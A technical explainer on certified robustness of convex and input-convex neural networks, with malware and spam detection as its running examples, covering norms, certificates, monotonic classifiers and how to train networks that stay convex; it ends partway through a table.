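# Convex classifiers for certified robustness, and what they cost in clean accuracy

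## Certified robustness and convex functions: the background

Certified robustness is the study of classifiers whose predictions can be proven stable. For a given input, a calculation on the classifier itself proves that no change below a stated size can alter the predicted class. A convex classifier is one of the simplest models with this property. It computes a single number, the score, and predicts class 1 if the score is positive and class 2 otherwise. The score is a convex function of the input, roughly one whose graph curves upward like a bowl, and this shape is enough to prove that a class 1 prediction survives small changes. The proof does not cover class 2 predictions, so the method suits problems in which an attacker wants to avoid being assigned to one particular class.

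Malware detection is such a problem. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that appending some strings to a known malicious program could get it past a Cylance antivirus product that relied on a neural network. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from a US centre that tracks software flaws, the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, though Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests. Cylance released a patch within three days of learning of the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific strings the researchers had used, but thought the model's remaining features almost certainly gave attackers enough to attempt another bypass.

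Commercial detectors now usually combine a list of known malicious byte patterns with several learned models, as Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. But Windows program files still have room for content that the program does not need, and attackers still use that room. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) assembled two large sets of altered malware and found that 98% of the first and 92% of the second evaded EMBER, a widely used research classifier. Those rates overstate the effect of the alterations, because EMBER had recognised only 42% of the originals in the first set and 73% in the second.

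### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier err. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the systematic study of such changes to two independent discoveries in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks. Biggio and colleagues evaded trained classifiers by treating the attack as a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers fail on altered images that a person cannot tell from the originals. Random noise of the same size rarely causes such errors, but an attacker can search for a worst-case perturbation and find one with little computation.

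The obvious defence is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging perturbation around each training input and teaches the model to withstand it. But the search is approximate, so training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, and developers can test the model only against existing attacks. Such defences have a poor record. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

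A certificate gives a radius around an input within which the predicted class provably stays the same, whatever the attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Brau and colleagues stress that having a certificate is different from being robust. A model may be very hard to attack successfully even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but the certified radius is small for inputs close to the decision boundary.

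A certificate proves that a classifier gives every nearby input the same label, but that label may be wrong. Evaluations therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a detector recognises 95 of 100 malicious test files and, for 80 of those, provably keeps the correct label after any change to ten bytes. Its clean accuracy on malware is 95%, and its certified accuracy at ten bytes is 80%. The detector may withstand ten-byte changes on more than 80 files, because the certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

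When only one class receives certificates, clean accuracy on the other class should appear with these figures. A useless detector that labels every file as malware would still have an unlimited certified radius on all of them.

### Measuring the size of a change

A "small" change to an input is usually defined by a norm, which measures the size of the change. For example, the change (3, −4) adds 3 to the first coordinate and subtracts 4 from the second. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 7. Its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 4. An ℓ1 limit therefore allows a big change to a few coordinates, while an ℓ∞ limit allows a slight change to all of them at once, such as a faint tint over a whole picture.

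Each norm has a dual norm, which measures slopes by how far a perturbation of size 1 can lower a linear score. Take the score 3x₁ − 4x₂, whose slopes are (3, −4). If the perturbation is measured in the ℓ1 norm, the attacker does best to change only x₂, which has the steeper slope, and the score falls by 4. In the ℓ2 norm, the attacker moves in the direction of steepest descent, and the score falls by 5. In the ℓ∞ norm, both coordinates can change by 1, and the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7.

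| Norm on the input change | Size of the change (3, −4) | Dual norm | Largest fall in 3x₁ − 4x₂ per unit of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 7 | ℓ∞ | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | ℓ2 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | ℓ1 | 7 |

For any norm, a change to the input lowers a linear score by at most the norm of the change times the dual norm of the score's slopes. The choice of norm matters a great deal when inputs have thousands of coordinates. The largest absolute slope, which sets the ℓ1 bound, may be tiny while the sum of the absolute slopes, which sets the ℓ∞ bound, is large. The same classifier can therefore have large ℓ1 certificates and small ℓ∞ ones.

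### Convex functions and their tangents

A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, g(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·g(x) + (1 − t)·g(y) for all x and y and every t between 0 and 1. For example, g(x) = x² − 1 is convex. Its values at −1 and 3 are 0 and 8, so the segment has height 4 at the midpoint x = 1, where the function is 0.

A subgradient at a point is the slope of a line (in more dimensions, a plane) that touches the graph there and never rises above it. For example, x² − 1 has slope 6 at x = 3, and the line 6x − 10 touches the graph there and lies below it everywhere else, because the gap between them is (x − 3)². At a smooth point the only subgradient is the derivative, but a corner has many. Any slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |x| at zero, for instance. Corners matter because most of the networks in question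 use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a corner at zero.

The sublevel set of a function is the set of inputs where its value is at or below some threshold. For x² − 1 and a threshold of zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1. Every sublevel set of a convex function is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. With a convex score, class 2 therefore occupies one convex region and class 1 occupies everything outside it. On a line, that region is a single interval, so class 2 can't occupy two separate intervals with class 1 between them.

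The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is 3 for 3x and 1 for |x|. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line, because it gets steeper without limit. Between −3 and 3, its constant is 6.

A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so a positive score stays positive wherever the tangent plane is positive. For example, the score x² − 1 equals 8 at x = 3, where its tangent has slope 6. The tangent reaches zero after a move of 8/6, about 1.33, so the score must be positive anywhere within that distance. The score actually reaches zero only after a move of 2, at x = 1, so the certificate is correct but conservative. In higher dimensions, the tangent plane's steepest rate of fall is the dual norm of the gradient, and dividing the score by it gives the certified radius.

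The argument works only for inputs with positive scores. The tangent gives a lower bound on the score, so it doesn't limit how fast a negative score can rise. At x = 0, for example, the score is −1 and the tangent is flat, yet changing x by slightly more than 1 in either direction moves the input into class 1.

An input-convex classifier applies a convex function to the raw input. A feature-convex classifier first passes the input through a feature map, a fixed function with a known Lipschitz constant, and applies the convex function to the result. The region for class 2 can then be nonconvex in the input space. If the map at most doubles distances, a certified radius of 4 in feature space guarantees a radius of at least 2 in input space.

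### Three other routes to a certificate

A Lipschitz-constrained network's output cannot change sharply when its input changes slightly. Designers build each layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs, which means the whole network never does either. One pass through the network then gives a certified radius, computed from the gap between the top two class scores. Ordinary networks also have Lipschitz constants, but multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound so loose that the certified radius is negligible. Constrained networks were long difficult to scale up. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled one design to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, over earlier networks of this type.

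Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and requires no knowledge of its internals. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The certified radius grows with the size of the majority. But each certificate typically takes thousands of classifications and holds only with high probability.

Bound propagation follows a whole region of possible inputs through the network. The exact set of outputs is too complicated to handle, so the method replaces it with a larger, simpler one. The replacement may include activations that no input produces, but it must never exclude a true one (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If the whole enlarged set stays within the right class, the prediction is safe. When the bounds are too loose to decide, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report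 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a tool of this kind, won the field's annual contest. Verifying a general ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the computation needed can grow steeply with the size of the network.

Certifying a prediction with a convex classifier takes one forward and one backward pass, is deterministic, and works for any of the norms above without retraining. The drawbacks are that one class gets no certificate and the score must be convex.

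### From polyhedra to feature-convex networks

Convex decision regions entered machine learning for reasons unrelated to attacks. A polyhedral classifier encloses one class in an intersection of half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the plane, three half-spaces can form a triangle. Manwani and Sastry explain in *Polyceptron* (2011) that these classifiers are hard to train because every point in the enclosed class must lie on the right side of all the boundaries, but a point outside need only violate one, and the data do not show which. Training would split into easy linear problems if this were known. Instead, the learner must guess how to divide the outside points among the boundaries, and the number of possible divisions grows very quickly. *Polyceptron* alternates between assigning points to boundaries and adjusting the boundaries, with no proof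 that the process converges.

Newer algorithms still face this difficulty. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) gives a method for data that keep a modest distance from the boundary. Its running time grows roughly like 2 to the power √n, where n is the number of dimensions. Known lower bounds show that a broad family of algorithms can't do much better. These are worst-case results, and real data may be easier to learn from.

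In *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine* (2014), Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues applied the idea to much larger datasets, including one with 1.1 million training examples for detecting malicious web addresses. Their score is the largest of several linear functions, which is always convex, so this was already an input-convex classifier, with one class inside a polytope and the other outside. They noticed that the two labels were therefore not interchangeable and, for their experiments, removed the asymmetry by combining two polytopes, one around each class. In training, plain gradient descent settled on poor solutions in which a few of the linear functions handled most of the outside examples and the others did nothing, so they added a rule that spread the examples more evenly.

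Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, replaced the single maximum with a deep network, which stays convex in its input if the weights after the first layer are nonnegative and the activation functions are convex and never decrease. They wanted to minimise a network's output over some of its inputs, rather than to make it robust. To fill in the missing part of a picture, for instance, one fixes the known pixels and searches for the values of the others that give the lowest output. Because the network is convex in its input, any local minimum of this search is also a global minimum. Training is still a nonconvex problem in the weights.

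Sivaprasad, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Convex Neural Networks*, then tried fully convex networks on ordinary image classification. These networks compute a convex score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. The difference between two convex scores is not generally convex, so the tangent argument does not carry over directly. Convex versions of simple fully connected networks had higher test accuracy than the unconstrained originals on five of six datasets. They also resisted overfitting. When trained on random labels, an ordinary network memorised them all, while the convex one learned nothing. Sivaprasad and colleagues considered this an advantage, which it is when labels are noisy.

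Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) linked convex classifiers to certification in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. They based their method on the asymmetry that the polytope machine had worked around. They assigned class 1 to the inputs an attacker wants to disguise and used the tangent plane to certify them. One of their tests used Malimg, a collection of malware files rendered as images with one pixel per byte. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ1 radius of r covers any change to up to r bytes. They call this test mainly illustrative, since an attacker who reorders unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does.

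Pfrommer and colleagues found in numerical tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, that no cat picture in the training set is a weighted average of the dog pictures, or vice versa. They proved that this is enough for some input-convex ReLU network to label all the cat and dog training pictures correctly. But the one they trained, without a feature map, labelled 73.4% of them correctly. They posed the open problem of training such a network to label them all correctly.

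## Deciding whether a problem suits a convex classifier

Pfrommer and colleagues formalized the one-sided problems that suit a convex classifier as the asymmetric robustness certification problem. Class 1 is the sensitive class, which attackers try to escape, and class 2 is everything else. The aim is to certify large radii for class 1 inputs while keeping clean accuracy on class 2 high.

The user balances these aims with a threshold τ. The classifier adds τ to the score g(x) and predicts class 1 if the sum is positive and class 2 otherwise. Raising τ moves inputs from class 2 into class 1. It also enlarges the certified radius of every input already in class 1, because it increases the sum without changing its slope.

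For the score x² − 1 used earlier, setting τ = 0 makes class 2 the interval from −1 to 1 and gives the input x = 3 a certified radius of 8/6, about 1.33. Raising τ to 0.75 shrinks the interval to between −0.5 and 0.5 and increases the radius to 8.75/6, about 1.46. Once τ exceeds 1, the classifier is useless because it assigns every input to class 1.

Pfrommer and colleagues show the whole trade-off by varying τ and plotting certified accuracy on class 1 against both the radius and the difference in clean accuracy between the classes. Computing this surface would take too long for most rival methods, so the comparisons use the τ at which the two clean accuracies are equal. A mail provider that needs to avoid losing legitimate messages would instead choose a lower τ and accept smaller certificates.

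### Which way attackers push

Spam filtering fits the asymmetric problem well, because someone who sends a phishing email wants the filter to treat it as ordinary mail and gains nothing if the filter blocks an ordinary message. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained ordinary spam filters on two public email collections and let an attacker with full knowledge of the filter append innocent words. Seven words were enough to get every spam message past the filter trained on the 2006 collection, and four for the 2007 collection.

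Malware authors likewise want their programs to pass as harmless, and fraudsters want their transactions or insurance claims to look genuine. In each case, the assumption covers both attackers' motives and what they can access. For example, a company might want a spam filter to block a competitor's newsletter, but it normally can't edit that newsletter. The lack of certificates for ordinary mail does little harm as long as senders control only their own messages.

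Convex classifiers suit traffic signs less well, because an attacker can cause harm with errors in either direction. Anyone can reach a sign, and small physical alterations can make an image classifier misread it. If a car's classifier decides whether a sign is a stop sign, an attacker who hides a stop sign from it may send the car into a junction without slowing, while one who makes another sign look like a stop sign may cause the car to brake hard in fast traffic. Certificates for stop signs alone would leave the second attack open, so a method that certifies both classes, such as randomized smoothing or a Lipschitz-constrained network, is a better choice.

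### The shape of the two regions

Even when attackers push in only one direction, the data must suit the classifier. An input-convex classifier always gives class 2 a closed convex region, where "closed" means that the region includes its own boundary. To prove this, absorb τ into the score and take two inputs x and y in class 2, so that g(x) and g(y) are both at most zero. For any point between them, convexity gives

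g(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·g(x) + (1 − t)·g(y) ≤ 0,

so that point is in class 2 as well. The region is closed because a convex function that is finite everywhere is also continuous. A sequence of inputs with scores at or below zero therefore can't converge to an input with a positive score.

Conversely, any nonempty closed convex set X can be the region for class 2. Let the score be an input's straight-line distance to the nearest point of X, which is zero on X and positive everywhere else, as required. To see that the score is convex, take inputs x and y whose nearest points in X are p and q, and any t between 0 and 1. The point tp + (1 − t)q also lies in X, and its distance from tx + (1 − t)y is at most t times the distance from x to p plus (1 − t) times the distance from y to q. The score at tx + (1 − t)y is therefore no larger than this bound. This score also gives the best possible ℓ2 certificates.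 Outside X its steepest slope is always 1, so the certified radius equals the true distance to class 2.

Pfrommer and colleagues call an ordered pair of sets (X₁, X₂) convexly separable if some nonempty closed convex set contains all of X₂ and none of X₁. By the two results above, these are exactly the pairs that an input-convex classifier can label without error, with X₁ as the sensitive class. *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (An, Boussaid and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple test for finite sets of examples. The convex hull of the class 2 examples (the set of all their weighted averages) must contain no class 1 example. Checking each class 1 example takes one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently.

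This condition is weaker than linear separability, which requires that the hulls of the two classes do not meet. For example, if one class contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other contains (0, 1) and (0, −1), the hulls are two line segments that cross at the origin, so no straight line separates the classes. But neither segment contains a point of the other class, so an input-convex classifier can label all four points correctly, whichever class is sensitive.

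Often an input-convex classifier can separate two classes only if a particular one of them is the sensitive class. Suppose class 1, the sensitive class, is a ring of points at distance 3 from the origin, and class 2 is a cluster of points within distance 1. A disc of radius 2 around the origin contains the whole cluster and none of the ring, and the score ‖x‖₂ − 2 gives every point on the ring an ℓ2 certified radius of 1. If the cluster is the sensitive class instead, the convex region must contain the ring. It must then also contain the origin, which is the midpoint of the ring points (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Since the origin is in the middle of the cluster, no input-convex classifier can separate the classes with the cluster as the sensitive class.

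The threat determines which class needs certificates, but the data may be separable only with the classes in the opposite order. A single family of malware might form a tight cluster surrounded by varied harmless programs. Swapping the labels would make the classes separable, but the certificates would then go to the harmless programs, which nobody is trying to disguise. Changing the representation is more useful. Appending the absolute value of each coordinate to the input is enough to make the malware cluster and the ring of harmless programs separable in both orders.

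### Earlier defences against added content

Researchers exploited the one-sidedness of spam and malware before anyone applied it to norm-based certificates. They observed that adding harmless content to a malicious file is easy, while removing the parts that do the damage is hard. A classifier whose score never falls when features are added is immune to any amount of such padding.

The simplest version is a linear score with no negative weights. Each feature records whether something, such as a word or byte sequence, is present, and its presence can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. A negative constant makes "harmless" the default verdict. Training pushes the weights of innocent features to zero. These features still help to set the constant, but an attacker gains nothing by adding them.

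Fleshman and colleagues applied this constraint to a model based on six-byte sequences from Windows programs. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences had defeated the ordinary version every time, but no addition could defeat the constrained one. They also constrained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Appending a section to malicious files defeated the ordinary network in 95.4% of cases and the constrained network in 0.6%. The remaining failures came from the special padding value that MalConv uses to fill short files. Malware files tended to be shorter, so the network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Appending content replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence that the file was malicious.

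A monotonic classifier generalises the idea beyond nonnegative weights. Increasing one or more features without decreasing any others never lowers its score. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, examined 13 categories of features to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. An attacker can easily import an unused library into a program but can't easily remove a needed one. A digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they encoded the absence of a trusted signature as the suspicious value. They dropped features that attackers could change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of eight categories.

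Their monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, against 74.6% for an ordinary classifier. The gap comes from both the monotonic constraint and the loss of about half the features. They also paired a monotonic classifier with an ordinary one and flagged a file if either did. One such pair detected 73% of malware, and attackers limited to the easy changes could not hide the 56% that its monotonic classifier detected by itself.

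Microsoft has run monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018. They detect less malware overall, but the company reported that one of them was alone in blocking malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft's account also shows how an assumption about direction can fail. Some attackers impersonate real businesses to obtain valid signing certificates, and the ransomware LockerGoga was signed with one. Incer and colleagues had partly allowed for this by trusting only well-known signers that had at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the study's data, but a certificate stolen from one of those signers would still help an attacker.

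Monotonicity protects a detector only if an attacker's changes can move its features in just one direction. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that many common features don't meet this condition. For example, a histogram records the proportion of each byte value in a file, so adding bytes of one value lowers the proportions of the others. On the standard EMBER features, which include such histograms, monotonic boosted trees resisted 73.5% of attacks, slightly fewer than the 75.0% for unconstrained trees. On 40 features selected to be hard to reduce, the monotonic trees resisted every attack but were much worse at separating malware from harmless programs.

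Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse. If a detector is robust, meaning that no sequence of the attacker's available transformations can turn a detected program into an undetected one, then it is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on some other set of features. For example, the detector's own verdict can serve as the only feature, since the attacker can't lower it. The result doesn't show how to find features that are both robust and informative.

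Richer features can reduce the loss in accuracy. A monotonic detector can't separate a malicious app from a harmless one that has all the same features and more, because it must score the harmless app at least as high. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found that this problem affected 32% of Android malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every text string extracted from the app. Their detector, MalSets, converts each string into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position and combines these maxima with nonnegative weights. Adding strings can't lower the maxima, so it can't lower the score. None of the five attacks they tried ever evaded MalSets, while the strongest evaded nearly all the ordinary detectors more than 95% of the time.

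MalSets still had an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) about a fifth lower than the same design without the monotonicity constraint. In the same tests, an earlier monotonic design based on boosted trees lost 37%, and Herzog and colleagues' monotonic versions of two older detectors lost 23% and 65%. On an easier dataset, the loss can almost disappear. Monotonic classifiers in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files.

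| Study and data | Measure | Ordinary model | One-sided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman and colleagues, Windows malware, byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2006 spam | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2007 spam | Accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Incer and colleagues, Windows malware | Detection at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
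| *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, PDF files | Accuracy | 99.9% | 99% on average |
| Gimenez and colleagues, Windows malware, 40 selected features, boosted trees | Area under the ROC curve | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Herzog and colleagues, Android malware | F1 score | 48.1% | 38.4% |

### What a norm covers and what it misses

Monotonic classifiers do not defend against an attacker who removes suspicious features. Herzog and colleagues, for example, exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model. A norm-based certificate covers any addition, removal or alteration within its radius, and nobody has to work out in advance which way each feature can move. Monotonicity, however, covers additions of any size, including those beyond the radius.

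A single ReLU network can offer both guarantees if none of its weights are negative, including those in the first layer, because its score is then both convex and monotonic. If an attacker raises some features and lowers others, monotonicity ensures that the score is at least as high as it would be if the attacker had only lowered features. The prediction is therefore safe whenever the reductions alone fall within the certified radius, however large the increases are. But the network must satisfy two constraints, either of which may reduce its accuracy.

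A norm compares two inputs position by position, which suits images better than programs. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place. In a file of 262,144 random bytes, with values scaled to between 0 and 1, neighbouring bytes would differ by a third on average, so the insertion would have an ℓ1 norm of about 87,000. Real files contain long runs of identical bytes, so the norm would be lower, but still very large for a one-byte edit.

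Edit distance handles this case properly. It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness under edit distance with a form of randomized smoothing that deletes bytes at random instead of adding noise. Applied to MalConv, it reached a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 byte edits. Its adjustable thresholds can also favour the malicious class, much as τ does.

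Any limit on the size of an attacker's changes may be the wrong model for malware. Gimenez and colleagues argue that nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can change as many as necessary as long as the program still works. Huang and colleagues reply, in effect, that many attacks proceed by repeated small edits, so edit distance is a reasonable measure of the attacker's effort in those cases. Both can be right about different attacks. A limit of 128 edits is relevant to an attacker who alters a file step by step, but it does not stop one who appends a large block of harmless content in a single operation.

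*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, points out that a certificate also doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with an input. A malicious file already misclassified into class 2 gets no certificate, and neither does a harmless file in that class. A harmless file misclassified into class 1 may have a large certified radius, in which case its author can't correct the mistake with a small change.

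### A checklist

The following questions help to decide whether a convex classifier suits a problem. One example, from Gimenez and colleagues, is a spam detector that compares the logos it recognises in an email with the sender's address. A scammer includes a bank's logo but alters it slightly so that the detector fails to recognise it.

1. Who can change the inputs, and which errors benefit them? If attackers can change inputs of both classes and profit from both errors, choose a method that certifies both. Here the scammer controls only the scam email and wants the detector to miss the logo.
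2. Which class do they want to escape? Make it class 1, and choose τ according to how many errors on class 2 are tolerable. Here class 1 is "contains this bank's logo", and an error on class 2 means that the detector sees the logo where there is none.
3. Does a norm describe their changes? List the cheapest ways to disguise an input and calculate the norm of each. If they mostly add content, consider a monotonic classifier, and if they insert or delete parts of a sequence, consider edit distance. The altered logo must still look genuine to the reader, so a limit on pixel changes is reasonable, although shifting the whole logo slightly could exceed it.
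4. Can a convex region contain class 2 and exclude class 1? Run the convex hull test on the training data in the order that the threat requires. If it fails, look for a feature map before considering a swap of the labels. Pictures of one logo may well form a cluster among all other pictures, which is the unfavourable order.

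## Building and training a network that stays convex

Once a problem has passed these checks, the next step is to train a convex score. The usual choice is an input-convex neural network (ICNN), which stays convex throughout training because its weights and activation functions are restricted.

### The layers and the proof of convexity

Amos and colleagues defined the ICNN layer by layer. With ReLU activations, the equations are

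z₁ = ReLU(C₁x + b₁),

zₖ = ReLU(Aₖzₖ₋₁ + Cₖx + bₖ) for each later hidden layer k,

g(x) = a·z + c·x + b, where z is the last hidden layer.

Here x is the input, or φ(x) if the classifier has a feature map. Every entry of the matrices Aₖ and the vector a must be zero or positive. The biases and the weights in Cₖ and c may have either sign. From the second layer on, Cₖ and c are passthrough connections, which link the input directly to a later layer.

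Convexity follows from two rules. The first, the sum rule, is that a weighted sum of convex functions is convex if no weight is negative. Multiplying each function's convexity inequality by its weight and adding the results proves this. A negative weight would reverse the inequality it multiplies.

The composition rule is that h(f(x)) is convex if f is convex and h is both convex and nondecreasing. For any inputs x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

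h(f(tx + (1 − t)y)) ≤ h(t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y)) ≤ t·h(f(x)) + (1 − t)·h(f(y)).

The first inequality holds because f is convex and h never decreases, and the second because h is convex. Convexity of h alone is not enough. If f(x) = |x| − 1 and h is the absolute value, the graph of h(f(x)) is shaped like a W. It equals 0 at x = −1 and x = 1 but 1 at their midpoint, so it is not convex.

In the first layer, C₁x + b₁ is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, so it satisfies the definition of convexity with equality whatever the signs of its weights. ReLU is convex and nondecreasing, so every unit in z₁ is convex. If every unit in zₖ₋₁ is convex, then Aₖzₖ₋₁ is convex by the sum rule, and adding the affine term Cₖx + bₖ keeps it convex. Every unit in zₖ is then convex by the composition rule. The same argument applies to each layer up to the last hidden one. The score is a sum of that layer's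 units with nonnegative weights, plus another affine term, so it is also convex.

Weights can safely be negative where they multiply the input itself, as in the first layer and the passthrough connections. Negative weights on hidden units can break convexity, because a unit such as ReLU(x) is convex and its negative is concave. The first activation function also has fewer restrictions than later ones. The convexity theorem in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) requires only that it be convex, since it acts on an affine function. An absolute value would be acceptable there but not in a later layer.

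An ICNN uses passthrough connections to carry the input to later layers because its hidden units can't relay it unchanged. In an ordinary ReLU network, two units can do this, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but the subtraction needs a negative weight on a hidden unit, which an ICNN forbids. Sivaprasad and colleagues instead replaced ReLU with ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, so that negative values could pass through. In their tests of three-layer networks on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a convex ReLU network had a test accuracy of 27%, one with passthrough connections 53%, and their ELU design 70%, compared with 64% for an unconstrained network.

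These networks had a separate convex score for each class, so their accuracies do not apply to a classifier with one score. The passthrough connections may also matter more for training than for what the network can represent. In *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, Hoedt and Klambauer (2023) chose the initial weights more carefully and trained ICNNs without these connections to the same performance as a nonconvex baseline.

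### A network small enough to draw

The following network has two inputs and two hidden units:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) − 1.

Its only negative weight is the −1 on x₁ in the second unit, which is allowed because it belongs to the first layer. Both output weights are 1, and the final −1 is a bias. The table gives the score at a grid of inputs, with class 2 in bold.

| | x₁ = −3 | x₁ = −2 | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 |
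|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | **0** | **−1** | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ = −1 | 1 | **0** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **0** |
| x₂ = −2 | **0** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** |

To find the exact boundary, consider which units are active. If neither is, the score is −1. If only the first is, the score is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and if only the second is, it is −x₁ + x₂ − 1. If both are active, the terms in x₁ cancel and the score is 3x₂ − 1. The score always equals the largest of these four expressions, so class 2 is the region where all three of these conditions hold:

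- x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1
- −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1
- x₂ ≤ 1/3

The region has a flat top from (−2/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 1/3). From the right corner, the boundary drops one unit for every two units to the right, and from the left corner, it drops one unit for every unit to the left. The region extends downward without limit, and everything outside it is class 1.

This score, like the convex polytope machine's, is the largest of several linear functions, but the network stores them more compactly. Two hidden units gave four linear functions here, and each additional unit can as much as double that number if the network has enough inputs.

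### Convolutions, pooling and normalization

The same rules cover most of the layers in an image classifier. A convolution is a weighted sum with the same weights at every position, so it preserves convexity if its weights are nonnegative. The first convolution can also have negative weights because it acts directly on the input. Max-pooling preserves convexity because the maximum of several convex functions is convex. A residual link also preserves convexity because it adds a layer's input to its output with a fixed weight of 1.

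Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each activation, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. In a trained network the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so the whole operation is affine. It preserves convexity if γ is zero or positive, whatever the sign of β. Before the first ReLU, γ can also be negative, because everything up to that point is affine in the input.

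Layer normalization can make the network non-convex. It computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input's activations, so it divides by a standard deviation that varies with the input.

Sivaprasad and colleagues at first kept the batch normalization scale γ positive in their convex networks, but found that the networks kept all their desirable properties without this constraint. Those properties, accuracy on new data and resistance to noisy labels, don't depend on exact convexity, but a robustness certificate does. Suppose, for example, that batch normalization with scale −1 and shift 1 turns a unit ReLU(x) into the score 1 − ReLU(x). At x = −1 the score is 1 and the tangent is flat, so the usual calculation would certify the input against changes of any size. Yet the score falls to zero at x = 1, which puts that input in class 2. One negative scale in a large network can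 cause the same error, and test accuracy would not reveal it.

### Keeping the weights nonnegative

Gradient descent does not enforce limits on the signs of weights, so training needs another way to impose them. The simplest method is clipping, which sets any negative weight to zero after each update. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, describe clipping as efficient and reliable but warn that it can slow training, because it cancels part of the update. A moderately higher learning rate often helps, though it can make training unstable. Siahkoohi (2026), in *A lift for input-convex neural net training*, notes that random variation between the small batches used to estimate gradients keeps pushing weights back across zero, so the set of weights clipped to zero keeps changing.

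The alternative is to compute each weight w from an unrestricted number u and train u instead. One way is to square u, so that w = u². Hoedt and Klambauer cite *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Nesterov, Arend Torres and colleagues, 2022) as an example of this. The gradient for u is 2u times the gradient for w, so it is zero at u = 0, and training can stall there even if a larger weight would reduce the loss.

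The exponential, w = eᵘ, and softplus, w = log(1 + eᵘ), avoid that problem because they never reach zero, but their slopes become tiny when u is well below zero. Siahkoohi calculates that with softplus, less than 5% of the gradient reaches u once u falls below −2.94, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.05. Such a weight barely changes during training and can stay small for a very long time.

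A soft penalty adds a term to the loss for each negative weight. This discourages negative weights but doesn't rule them out, so any that remain after training must be set to zero before the network can be certified, and its accuracy measured again.

| Method | Rule | Is every weight nonnegative? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
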